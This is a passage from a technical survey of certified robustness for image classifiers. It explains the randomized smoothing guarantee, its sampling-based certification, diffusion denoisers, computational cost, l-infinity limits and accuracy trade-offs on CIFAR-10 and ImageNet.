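Suppose f assigns the noisy copies of x to the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then g returns that class for every image within an ℓ2 distance of less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The radius is about σ if the classifier assigns 84% of the noisy copies to the top class, and about 2σ if it assigns 97.7%.

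A more general formula also uses an upper bound q on the probability of every other class, and gives a radius of σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). This helps when many classes share the remaining probability. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the general formula gives a radius of about 0.51σ, while the simple one cannot certify any radius. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining probability usually goes to a single runner-up class, so they set q = 1 − p, which reduces the general formula to the simple one.

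### Why no larger radius follows from the votes

The theorem uses only one fact about the base network, the probability p. The radius must therefore hold for every network with that p, including the least robust one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, identifies this network.

Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The noisy copies now form a cloud around x + δ instead of x. At any point z, the density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is

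exp((δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst network gives the top class a share p of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. To do this, it assigns the top class to the points where the ratio is lowest. These are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attack, the top class keeps a share of

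Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This lower bound on the top class's share of the votes is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the theorem. For example, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, an attack of size 0.25 leaves the top class at least 91% of the votes. An attack of size 0.5 leaves it at least 63%, and the guarantee ends at an attack size of 0.58.

For any larger attack, the network with the flat boundary has the same p and gives a different answer, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The radius is exact for linear classifiers. The linear classifier in the first section had margin 2, weights (3, −4) and a true ℓ2 radius of 0.4. With σ = 0.25, its noisy copies keep their label with probability Φ(0.4/0.25), or 94.5%, and the formula returns 0.4.

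For other networks, the certified radius can be far too small. In one example, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the base network returns "no" on an interval centred on zero and "yes" everywhere else. When the input is zero, 49% of the noisy samples fall inside the interval, so "yes" has a probability of 51%. For any other input, fewer samples fall inside it, so "yes" is more likely still. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "yes" for every input, but the certified radius at zero is only 0.025.

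### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure, CERTIFY, estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and fails with probability at most α.
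4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because part of the winning label's count in the first step may be due to chance. If that label is not the top class, its true probability is at most one half, so the procedure will almost always abstain rather than certify it.

Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image get the top label, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower confidence bound is about 0.9890. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. Using the observed share directly would give 0.58, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius only slightly.

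It matters much more when the vote is unanimous. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for α = 0.001 and n = 100,000. The radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ, or about 0.95 for σ = 0.25, even if the network gives every possible image the same label. The table shows both cases for these values of α and σ.

| Noisy copies | Radius with 99% of the votes | Radius with all the votes |
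|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in samples raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the one before. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. The practical way to certify larger radii is to add more noise. On a graph of certified accuracy against radius, the curve drops suddenly to zero at the largest certifiable radius.

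For any one image, the chance of a false certificate is at most α, though a whole test set can contain several. The certificate applies to an ideal smoothed classifier whose probabilities are known exactly. A deployed system has to estimate the label from a limited number of votes, and Cohen and colleagues provide a second procedure, PREDICT, for this. It draws perhaps 100 noisy copies, returns the top label if its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. With two classes and α = 0.001, the top label needs at least 67 of 100 votes. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong.

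An attacker can exploit these abstentions. In the example with p = 0.99, an attack of size 0.5 is inside the certified radius but may cut the correct label's share of the vote to 63%. PREDICT would then usually abstain with 100 copies and answer correctly with 10,000. The certificate guarantees with high confidence that PREDICT won't return a different label, but PREDICT may still abstain.

### Training the base network on noise

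The theorem holds for any base network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy images consistently. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, which is 24 times the certified radius of 0.57. If a network is trained only on clean photographs, its predictions for noisy copies of the same image are spread over several labels.

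The simplest remedy is noise augmentation, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image, normally with the same σ as in certification. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, show that certified accuracy falls sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without it. However, noise augmentation usually lowers clean accuracy and requires retraining an existing classifier.

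Noise augmentation alone does not train the classifier to keep its vote stable when the image is changed slightly. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore attacks the smoothed classifier during training. Its method, SmoothAdv, averages the network's class probabilities over several noisy copies of an image and searches for a small change to the image that lowers the average for the true class. It then trains the network on noisy copies of the changed image. The average approximates the vote that the certificate depends on, whereas an attack on the base network using a single noisy copy would mostly exploit that copy's particular noise.

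Other methods train the network without the attack. MACER includes the certified radius in the training loss. Consistency regularization penalizes the network when its prediction on one noisy copy of an image differs from its average prediction over several copies. Two copies per image are enough in practice.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and other colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the classifier unchanged. It puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it. The two together form the base network:

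f(x + ν) = classifier(denoiser(x + ν)).

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the certificate remains valid however badly the denoiser works. A poor denoiser only costs votes.

The first denoisers had to be trained for the purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a published diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. In training, a diffusion model receives images of the form

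√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1 and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the timestep t increases. Smoothing produces x + ν instead. Multiplying that by √α_t gives the same form, provided that

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

Each noise level therefore corresponds to one timestep. The conversion must also account for the pixel scale, because these diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual. Noise of 0.25 on the usual scale becomes 0.5, which gives α_t = 0.8. The certified radius must then be halved to convert it back to the usual scale.

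A diffusion model normally generates an image in many small steps, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that denoising this way takes computation proportional to the timestep. Carlini and colleagues instead run the model once and use its first estimate of the clean image, which is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The standard procedure adds fresh noise at every step and fills in details that were not in the original, which sometimes turns the picture into one of another class. A single step was therefore more accurate as well as faster. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single step, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

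Training a diffusion model on a wide range of noise levels, as is usual, also makes it a better denoiser at any one level. At σ = 0.5, an off-the-shelf classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of CIFAR-10 images denoised by a model trained on the full range, compared with 60.1% for a model trained only at that noise level.

With strong noise, even a single denoising step can add content that was not in the original image, and denoised images differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images reduces this mismatch. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) refines this approach by using the classifier's confidence to detect images with added content and exclude them from fine-tuning.

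### What a certificate costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on one graphics card, and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. The full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours. Larger base networks take longer. The diffusion model and classifier that Carlini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 process 825 noisy images per second on an Nvidia A100, so 100,000 samples for one image take about two minutes. The whole test set would take two weeks on one A100.

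The easiest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. In the table above, an image with 99% of the votes loses only 0.02 of its radius when the sample falls from 100,000 to 10,000. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method by Chen and colleagues that looks for the smallest sample that keeps the loss of radius within a chosen limit. Other methods stop sampling as soon as the votes are decisive. They need a different confidence bound, because repeatedly checking the Clopper–Pearson bound and stopping when it is favourable would make false certificates more likely. Voracek (2024) uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often they are checked. Some methods instead reuse results from one classifier to certify a slightly modified version of it. *RRISE* (2026) points out that these methods reduce the average computation but still have to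 run the network on noisy images for every new input.

Lin and colleagues try to avoid running the network on many noisy copies of each image. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, runs the network once on the clean image and approximates it near that image with a linear function. Gaussian noise in the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian class scores, which the method converts into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. Sampling from this distribution takes almost no time. They report nearly ten times less computation per certificate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi.

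It is less clear whether the result should be called a certificate. The confidence interval covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the votes the real network would give. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the certificate, but they derive the linear approximation for small noise, and smoothing noise is not small. For example, suppose the margin for a single input x is 0.5 − x² and σ = 1. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the linear approximation predicts that the top class gets every vote, when it actually gets 52%. The formula gives an unlimited radius for the predicted votes and a radius of about 0.05σ for the actual votes.

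*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), proposes ProxC, a method with an explicitly weaker guarantee. ProxC replaces the slow check with a quick one, such as whether the network's top score on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using a calibration set of unlabelled images so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs pass the check even though an attack has changed their predicted label.

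The smoothing theorem also limits how much an attack can change this error rate, because the rate is an average over random noise. To keep it below 5% under attacks of size 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the simplest version of ProxC uses a stricter target on clean images of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%.

On ImageNet with these settings, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images using 2,000 network runs per image. ProxC approved 56% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. When it used the slower check on images the quick one rejected, it approved 72% with an average of 829 runs. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an ordinary certificate bounds the chance of error for each image, while ProxC bounds an average over all images and may fail far more often on one class than on another. ProxC's guarantee may be enough for filtering a stream of photographs, but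 it can't support a claim about a single image.

### Large networks and small ℓ∞ radii

Smoothing can certify networks far larger than a verifier can handle. Carlini and colleagues used it to certify ImageNet predictions with a diffusion model of 552 million parameters and a transformer of 305 million. The transformer's attention layers cause no difficulty because smoothing does not require analysing them.

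The guarantees are much weaker in the ℓ∞ norm. Cohen and colleagues show that the set of changes that Gaussian noise certifies is exactly an ℓ2 ball, so an ℓ2 radius of R gives an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.57 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.6/255. Certifying a radius of 8/255 when the top class gets 99% of the votes would take noise of about σ = 0.75, three quarters of the full brightness range. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the same ℓ2 radius gives only 0.37/255, less than the smallest difference between two stored values.

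Replacing the Gaussian with another distribution doesn't help much. Suppose the noise is independent across pixel values and has standard deviation s, whatever its distribution, and the base network uses only the average of all d values. Averaging shrinks the noise to s/√d and makes it nearly Gaussian, but an attacker who adds ε to every value still moves the average by ε. If the top class gets 99% of the votes, shifting every value by about 2.33 s/√d is enough to reverse the majority. Since smoothing uses only the votes, its certificate has to hold for this network too. With s = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, a certificate based on a 99% vote therefore can't cover changes much larger than 2.7/255 to every pixel value.

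Three papers from 2020 prove more general limits, each with its own assumptions.

- Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for every base network. For an ℓ∞ radius of ε, the noise in 99% of the pixel values must then have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d. The constant depends on how far the top class leads.
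- Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise is independent and has the same distribution in every value. For a broad class of such distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius falls as 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise.
- Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, assume that the certificate uses only the label frequencies under noise. In high dimensions, no such method can certify ℓ∞ radii much larger than order 1/√d and still have nontrivial accuracy.

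These limits are most severe when the noise level is fixed. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. A network can therefore use four times the σ at the higher resolution and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. Since √d is also four times larger, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same as long as the extra pixels are redundant.

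Later methods try to avoid these limits by dropping one of the assumptions. Double sampling (Li and colleagues, 2022) also counts votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case base networks. Under assumptions about how reliably the base network classifies noisy images, the ℓ2 radius can grow as √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant. Lyu and colleagues (2024) target the ℓ∞ norm directly. Their method uses part of a fixed noise budget to find the relevant parts of the image, masks everything else, and uses the remaining budget to classify the masked image. The effective dimension is smaller when fewer pixels are relevant. Neither approach gives a comparable gain for an arbitrary base network.

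### Different noise for different images

No single σ is best for every image in a test set. Weak noise limits the radius for every image, but noise strong enough to allow large radii makes the harder images unrecognisable. The next section gives the accuracies. Choosing σ separately for each image would help, but the obvious way of doing so is unsound.

The theorem compares the votes at x and at x + δ under the same noise. If σ depends on the image, an attack can change the noise level as well as the image. For example, a base network might take a single number and return "yes" between −0.5 and 0.5 and "no" elsewhere, with σ set to 0.25 for inputs within 0.1 of zero and to 1 for all others. At zero, "yes" gets 95.4% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.42. At 0.2, well inside that radius, σ is 1 and "yes" gets only 38% of the votes, so the prediction changes and the certificate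 is false.

Making σ vary smoothly is impractical because even a slight change of σ is easy to detect in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of 13.9 ± 0.18 at σ = 0.25 and about 14.4 at σ = 0.26. A worst-case base network could distinguish the two by length alone and return different predictions. Súkeník and colleagues (2022) proved guarantees for varying noise, but only for noise levels that barely change from one image to the next. Others divided the input space into regions with a constant σ and stored the regions as test images arrived. The result for an image then depends on which images came before it, and the system can't process images in parallel.

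Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restore the proof by certifying the choice of noise level as well. They treat that choice as a classification problem whose classes are a few allowed noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. A second network, the variance estimator, predicts the best level for the image. They smooth this network with its own fixed σ, so the ordinary theorem gives a radius R_σ within which the chosen level stays the same. They then smooth the classifier with the chosen level and certify a radius R_c in the usual way. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

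To prove this, let x₀ be the original image and x any image whose distance from x₀ is less than both radii. Because x is within R_σ, the system uses the same noise level for x as for x₀. Because x is also within R_c, the classifier with that fixed noise level returns the same label for both. The noise level may vary in any way outside this ball. In the example above, the noise level is constant only up to a distance of 0.1, so a sound certificate would have a radius of at most 0.1 instead of 0.42.

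Each of the two certificates can fail, and the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of their separate chances. Assigning each certificate half of the total α = 0.001 keeps the overall confidence at 99.9%. This reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 for a 99% vote with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples. The extra computation is a bigger drawback. With 10,000 samples, certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

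To train the variance estimator, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every noise level, using only 100 samples, and record the radii. They then give each level a target weight proportional to the exponential of its radius, rather than labelling the image with only the best level, because some wrong choices reduce the radius more than others. If three levels give radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, a wrong choice reduces the radius from 1.6 to 0, and the middle level gets a weight of 0.71. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a wrong choice reduces the radius by only 0.1, and the middle level gets a weight of 0.36. Computing these radii is by far the most computationally demanding part of training, and for ImageNet it took 128 graphics cards about 42 hours.

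The estimator's choice of noise level must also be stable, because the final radius can't exceed R_σ, the radius within which that choice is certified not to change. An image near the border between two noise levels gets a small certificate even if every fixed level would have given it a large one. Consistency regularization reduces the number of images limited by R_σ, but it also makes the estimator pick the best level less often.

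## Choosing a method and a radius, and what they cost in accuracy

Making a classifier certifiably robust lowers its clean accuracy by an amount that depends on the norm, the radius and the method. Mao and colleagues trained one seven-layer design on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The network classifies 91.3% of the test images correctly after ordinary training, but at most 54.3% after certified training for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A verifier proves that the network with 54.3% clean accuracy is correct and robust on only 35.4% of the images.

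### Results on CIFAR-10

The table lists strong results for certified training, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing. E marks systems trained on images outside the CIFAR-10 training set, whether photographs or generated pictures. P marks results from preprints.

| Perturbation set | System | Clean | Certified | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT (certified training) | 79.2% | 65.1% | P |
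| ℓ∞, 2/255 | MTL-IBP (certified training) | 78.8% | 64.4% | |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | SortNet (Lipschitz) | 67.7% | 56.9% | |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet (Lipschitz) | 54.8% | 40.4% | |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT (certified training) | 53.7% | 35.8% | P |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | MTL-IBP (certified training) | 54.3% | 35.4% | |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% | E, P |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | P |
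| ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% | E, P |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | AOL (Lipschitz) | 71.6% | 49.0% | |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | E, P |
| ℓ2, 0.75 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 38.2% | E, P |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 28.6% | E, P |

The ℓ∞ figures come from Melis and colleagues, who took the MTL-IBP results from CTBench. The Lipschitz figures for ℓ2 come from Hu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues measured the smoothing results using Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser and classifier. The smoothing guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence, while the others are deterministic.

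A few published certified accuracies are higher. Altstidl and colleagues reported 41.78% at ℓ∞ 8/255 in a 2023 preprint, by also training SortNet on generated images. Salman, Li and colleagues reported 68.2% at ℓ∞ 2/255 in 2019, using SmoothAdv and extra unlabelled photographs. They smoothed in the ℓ2 norm and used the fact that an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. Their figure is three points above AD-CERT's, but the guarantee is probabilistic. With the same method they reached 81% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 40% at 1.0.

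Progress has been slow. At ℓ∞ 2/255, the best deterministic certified accuracy for a ReLU network rose from 60.5% in 2020 to 65.1% in 2026. At 8/255 it rose from 35.0% in 2021 to 35.8%, while clean accuracy rose more, from 48.9% to 53.7%.

Using a certificate for one norm to cover another works only at small radii. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the best smoothed classifier that Sun and colleagues tested certifies 8.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75. SortNet, which certifies ℓ∞ robustness directly, certifies 40.4% at 8/255.

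### The gap to accuracy under attack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, its best network in late 2020 had an empirical robust accuracy of 65.87%. In a copy of the ranking from about 2024, in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, the best network has 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, and was trained with 50 million synthetic images. *Auto-ART* (2026) still treats the runner-up, at 70.69%, as the state of the art, though newer entries may be higher.

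SortNet's certified accuracy is about 31 points below that 71.07%, and its clean accuracy is about 38 points lower. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with the adversarial method EDAC and with two certified training methods, and their results suggest that the verifiers are not the cause.

| Training | Radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 2/255 | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% |
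| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| EDAC | 8/255 | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |

At 8/255, the distance from RobustBench's 71.1% to MTL-IBP's 35.4% has three parts:

- 28.6 points separate the leaderboard's network from the small one that EDAC trained. Neither has a certificate, so this part reflects the larger network, the synthetic images and other differences in training.
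- 6.5 points separate EDAC from MTL-IBP under attack. This is robustness that the network loses when training makes it certifiable.
- 0.6 points separate MTL-IBP's accuracy under attack from its certified accuracy. A perfect verifier could recover no more than this.

The first two figures are approximate because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Even so, better verifiers would barely raise these networks' certified accuracy at 8/255, though they could add up to 3.3 points at 2/255.

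### Reading a frontier

Plotting a network's certified accuracy against radius gives a curve that starts at its clean accuracy. One network is better than another for every purpose only if its curve is higher everywhere. When two curves cross, the choice depends on the radius the user needs. The table gives four points on the curve of each of several Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues compared.

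| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
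| LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated training images, the larger LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 13.4 points higher than AOL's, but AOL's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 is 5.7 points higher. If the certified-accuracy curves are roughly straight between the measured radii, they cross at about 83/255. LipNeXt is the better choice below that radius, and AOL may be preferable above it.

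Even at 108/255, the answer depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker alters a randomly chosen share q of the images by up to 108/255 and leaves the rest alone. The guaranteed accuracy is then

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × certified accuracy.

This comes to 85.0 − 41.7q for LipNeXt and 71.6 − 22.6q for AOL, so AOL gives the better guarantee only if the attacker alters more than 70% of the images. An attacker who picks out the vulnerable images does more damage than this formula predicts, so certified accuracy deserves more weight in that case.

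When LipNeXt is trained with generated images, its curve lies above AOL's at all four points. The comparison isn't quite fair, since AOL was trained without them, but it shows that a frontier describes only the systems tested so far and can move.

### How noise changes the curve

In smoothing, the noise level σ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and radius. Sun and colleagues ran the same denoiser and classifier at three noise levels, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each radius, where radius 0 means clean accuracy. It also includes two methods that choose the noise level for each image, Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing and Jeong and Shin's earlier Multiscale.

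| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual smoothing | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

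Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 38.6 points. With 10,000 noisy copies, no certified radius can exceed about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Weaker noise certifies more images until the required radius is close to its limit. At radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 is best, and at 0.75 it is only three points behind σ = 0.5. At 1.5, σ = 0.5 certifies 11.2% of images and σ = 1.0 certifies 10.3%. A user should therefore start with the smallest σ whose limit exceeds the required radius and compare it with the next one up.

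Dual smoothing's certified accuracy is 6.1 points higher than Multiscale's at radius 0.5 and 5.7 points higher at 0.75, which the paper reports as relative gains of 15.6% and 20.0%. However, a fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 beats fine-tuned dual smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.25. It also has higher clean accuracy and doesn't require fine-tuning the classifier. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where σ = 0.5 certifies 52.4% of images at radius 1 and fine-tuned dual smoothing certifies 48.0%.

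The main reason to use dual smoothing is to certify radii that σ = 0.5 cannot reach. At a radius of 1.75, fine-tuned dual smoothing certifies slightly more CIFAR-10 images than smoothing with σ = 1.0, and its clean accuracy is 22.5 percentage points higher. It takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing, so it suits users who need both clean accuracy and some very large certified radii.

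### The loss weight and the training radius

In certified training, the corresponding setting is the weight α on the interval loss. MTL-IBP with α = 1 is plain IBP, so comparing the two methods shows the effect of lowering α. At ℓ∞ 2/255, lowering α to 0.01 raises clean accuracy by 11.3 points and certified accuracy by 8.4. At 8/255, the best value is 0.5, which raises clean accuracy by 5.8 points and leaves certified accuracy almost unchanged.

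Melis and colleagues saw a similar pattern with AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, where they tried eight values of α between 0.05 and 0.0005. As α fell, clean accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply. Users therefore face a trade-off between the two only when α is below the value where certified accuracy peaks.

Lipschitz networks have a training radius instead. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet twice, setting the largest radius in training to 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify. The two-billion-parameter network for radius 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy and certifies 41.2% of images at that radius. The network for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and certifies 22.4%. Training for a radius seven times as large therefore lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, a loss that applies even when no one attacks the classifier.

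### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict in the data

Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The data themselves may force a choice between accuracy and robustness, as Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 using an artificial dataset. In a version with round numbers, the label is +1 or −1, and one input value equals the label 95% of the time. Another 3,071 values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of only 0.1 times the label.

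Each weak value alone is a poor predictor of the label, but their average has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.018, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who may shift every value by 0.2 can turn a mean of 0.1 into −0.1, and the average then gives the wrong answer almost every time. A classifier that uses only the strong value withstands the attack, but its accuracy is 95%, because the last five points of clean accuracy on these data depend on the weak values that an attacker can reverse.

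Mangal and colleagues reject this as a model of image classification. In the artificial data, the two classes overlap, so two almost identical inputs can have different true labels. But the concept of an adversarial example depends on a tiny change leaving the true label unchanged.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets and found them much larger than the usual attack radii. If every such pair is at least 2r apart, a classifier that returns the class of the nearest image in the dataset is perfectly accurate on those images and robust to any change smaller than r. Such a change leaves an image within r of its original position and more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

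Mangal and colleagues go further and argue that certification adds no trade-off of its own. They cite a 2023 result by Leino, a co-author, that for any separated data there is a function whose margin divided by its Lipschitz constant equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. A classifier based on this function is accurate and robust, and a single check that takes little compute certifies it without underestimating any radius.

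These results refute the claim that robustness must always reduce accuracy, but they don't show how to learn a classifier that is both robust and accurate. Returning the class of the nearest stored image is a poor way to recognise new photographs. The measured distances also apply only to images in the datasets, and new images of different classes could be closer together. Mangal and colleagues accept that the ideal function may be hard to learn, and that a standard network needs extra capacity to approximate it.

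The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) formalizes the difficulty of finding a robust classifier. It describes a family of data distributions that each have a perfectly robust classifier. For each distribution, a simple algorithm can also learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy from samples, because the sign of one input value always gives the label. The paper argues that finding a robust classifier takes more data than finding this accurate one.

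For example, suppose one pixel is slightly brighter for cats than for dogs, and the rest of the picture determines the label through a large, arbitrary lookup table. A learner can discover the pixel rule from a few pictures, but an attacker can reverse the brightness difference by slightly changing that pixel. A classifier that uses the table is robust, but learning the table requires examples of every entry.

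### Loose bounds, network size and data

If the data don't force the loss of accuracy, the cause must be the methods or what they have to learn from. In the networks of Mao and colleagues, most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from making robustness provable. At 2/255, adversarial training with EDAC lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points compared with ordinary training, and going from EDAC to MTL-IBP, which makes the robustness provable, lowers it by another 10.4. At 8/255, the two drops are 12.3 and 24.7 points.

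Larger networks lose less accuracy when they are made robust without a certificate. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared RobustBench's networks at ℓ∞ 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust networks were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images, while the small network lost 12.3 points.

Loose bounds explain part of the accuracy lost when training for provable robustness. At a radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 11.3 points higher than IBP's because it relies less on interval bounds.

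Lipschitz networks with orthogonal layers have much tighter bounds, but they still lose accuracy. Trained without extra images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has 85.0% clean accuracy, while an ordinary network on RobustBench has 94.8%. Much of this difference must come from something other than loose bounds, and the obvious candidates are capacity and data.

In the frontier table, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images than on new ones. More capacity alone is not enough to raise certified accuracy on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

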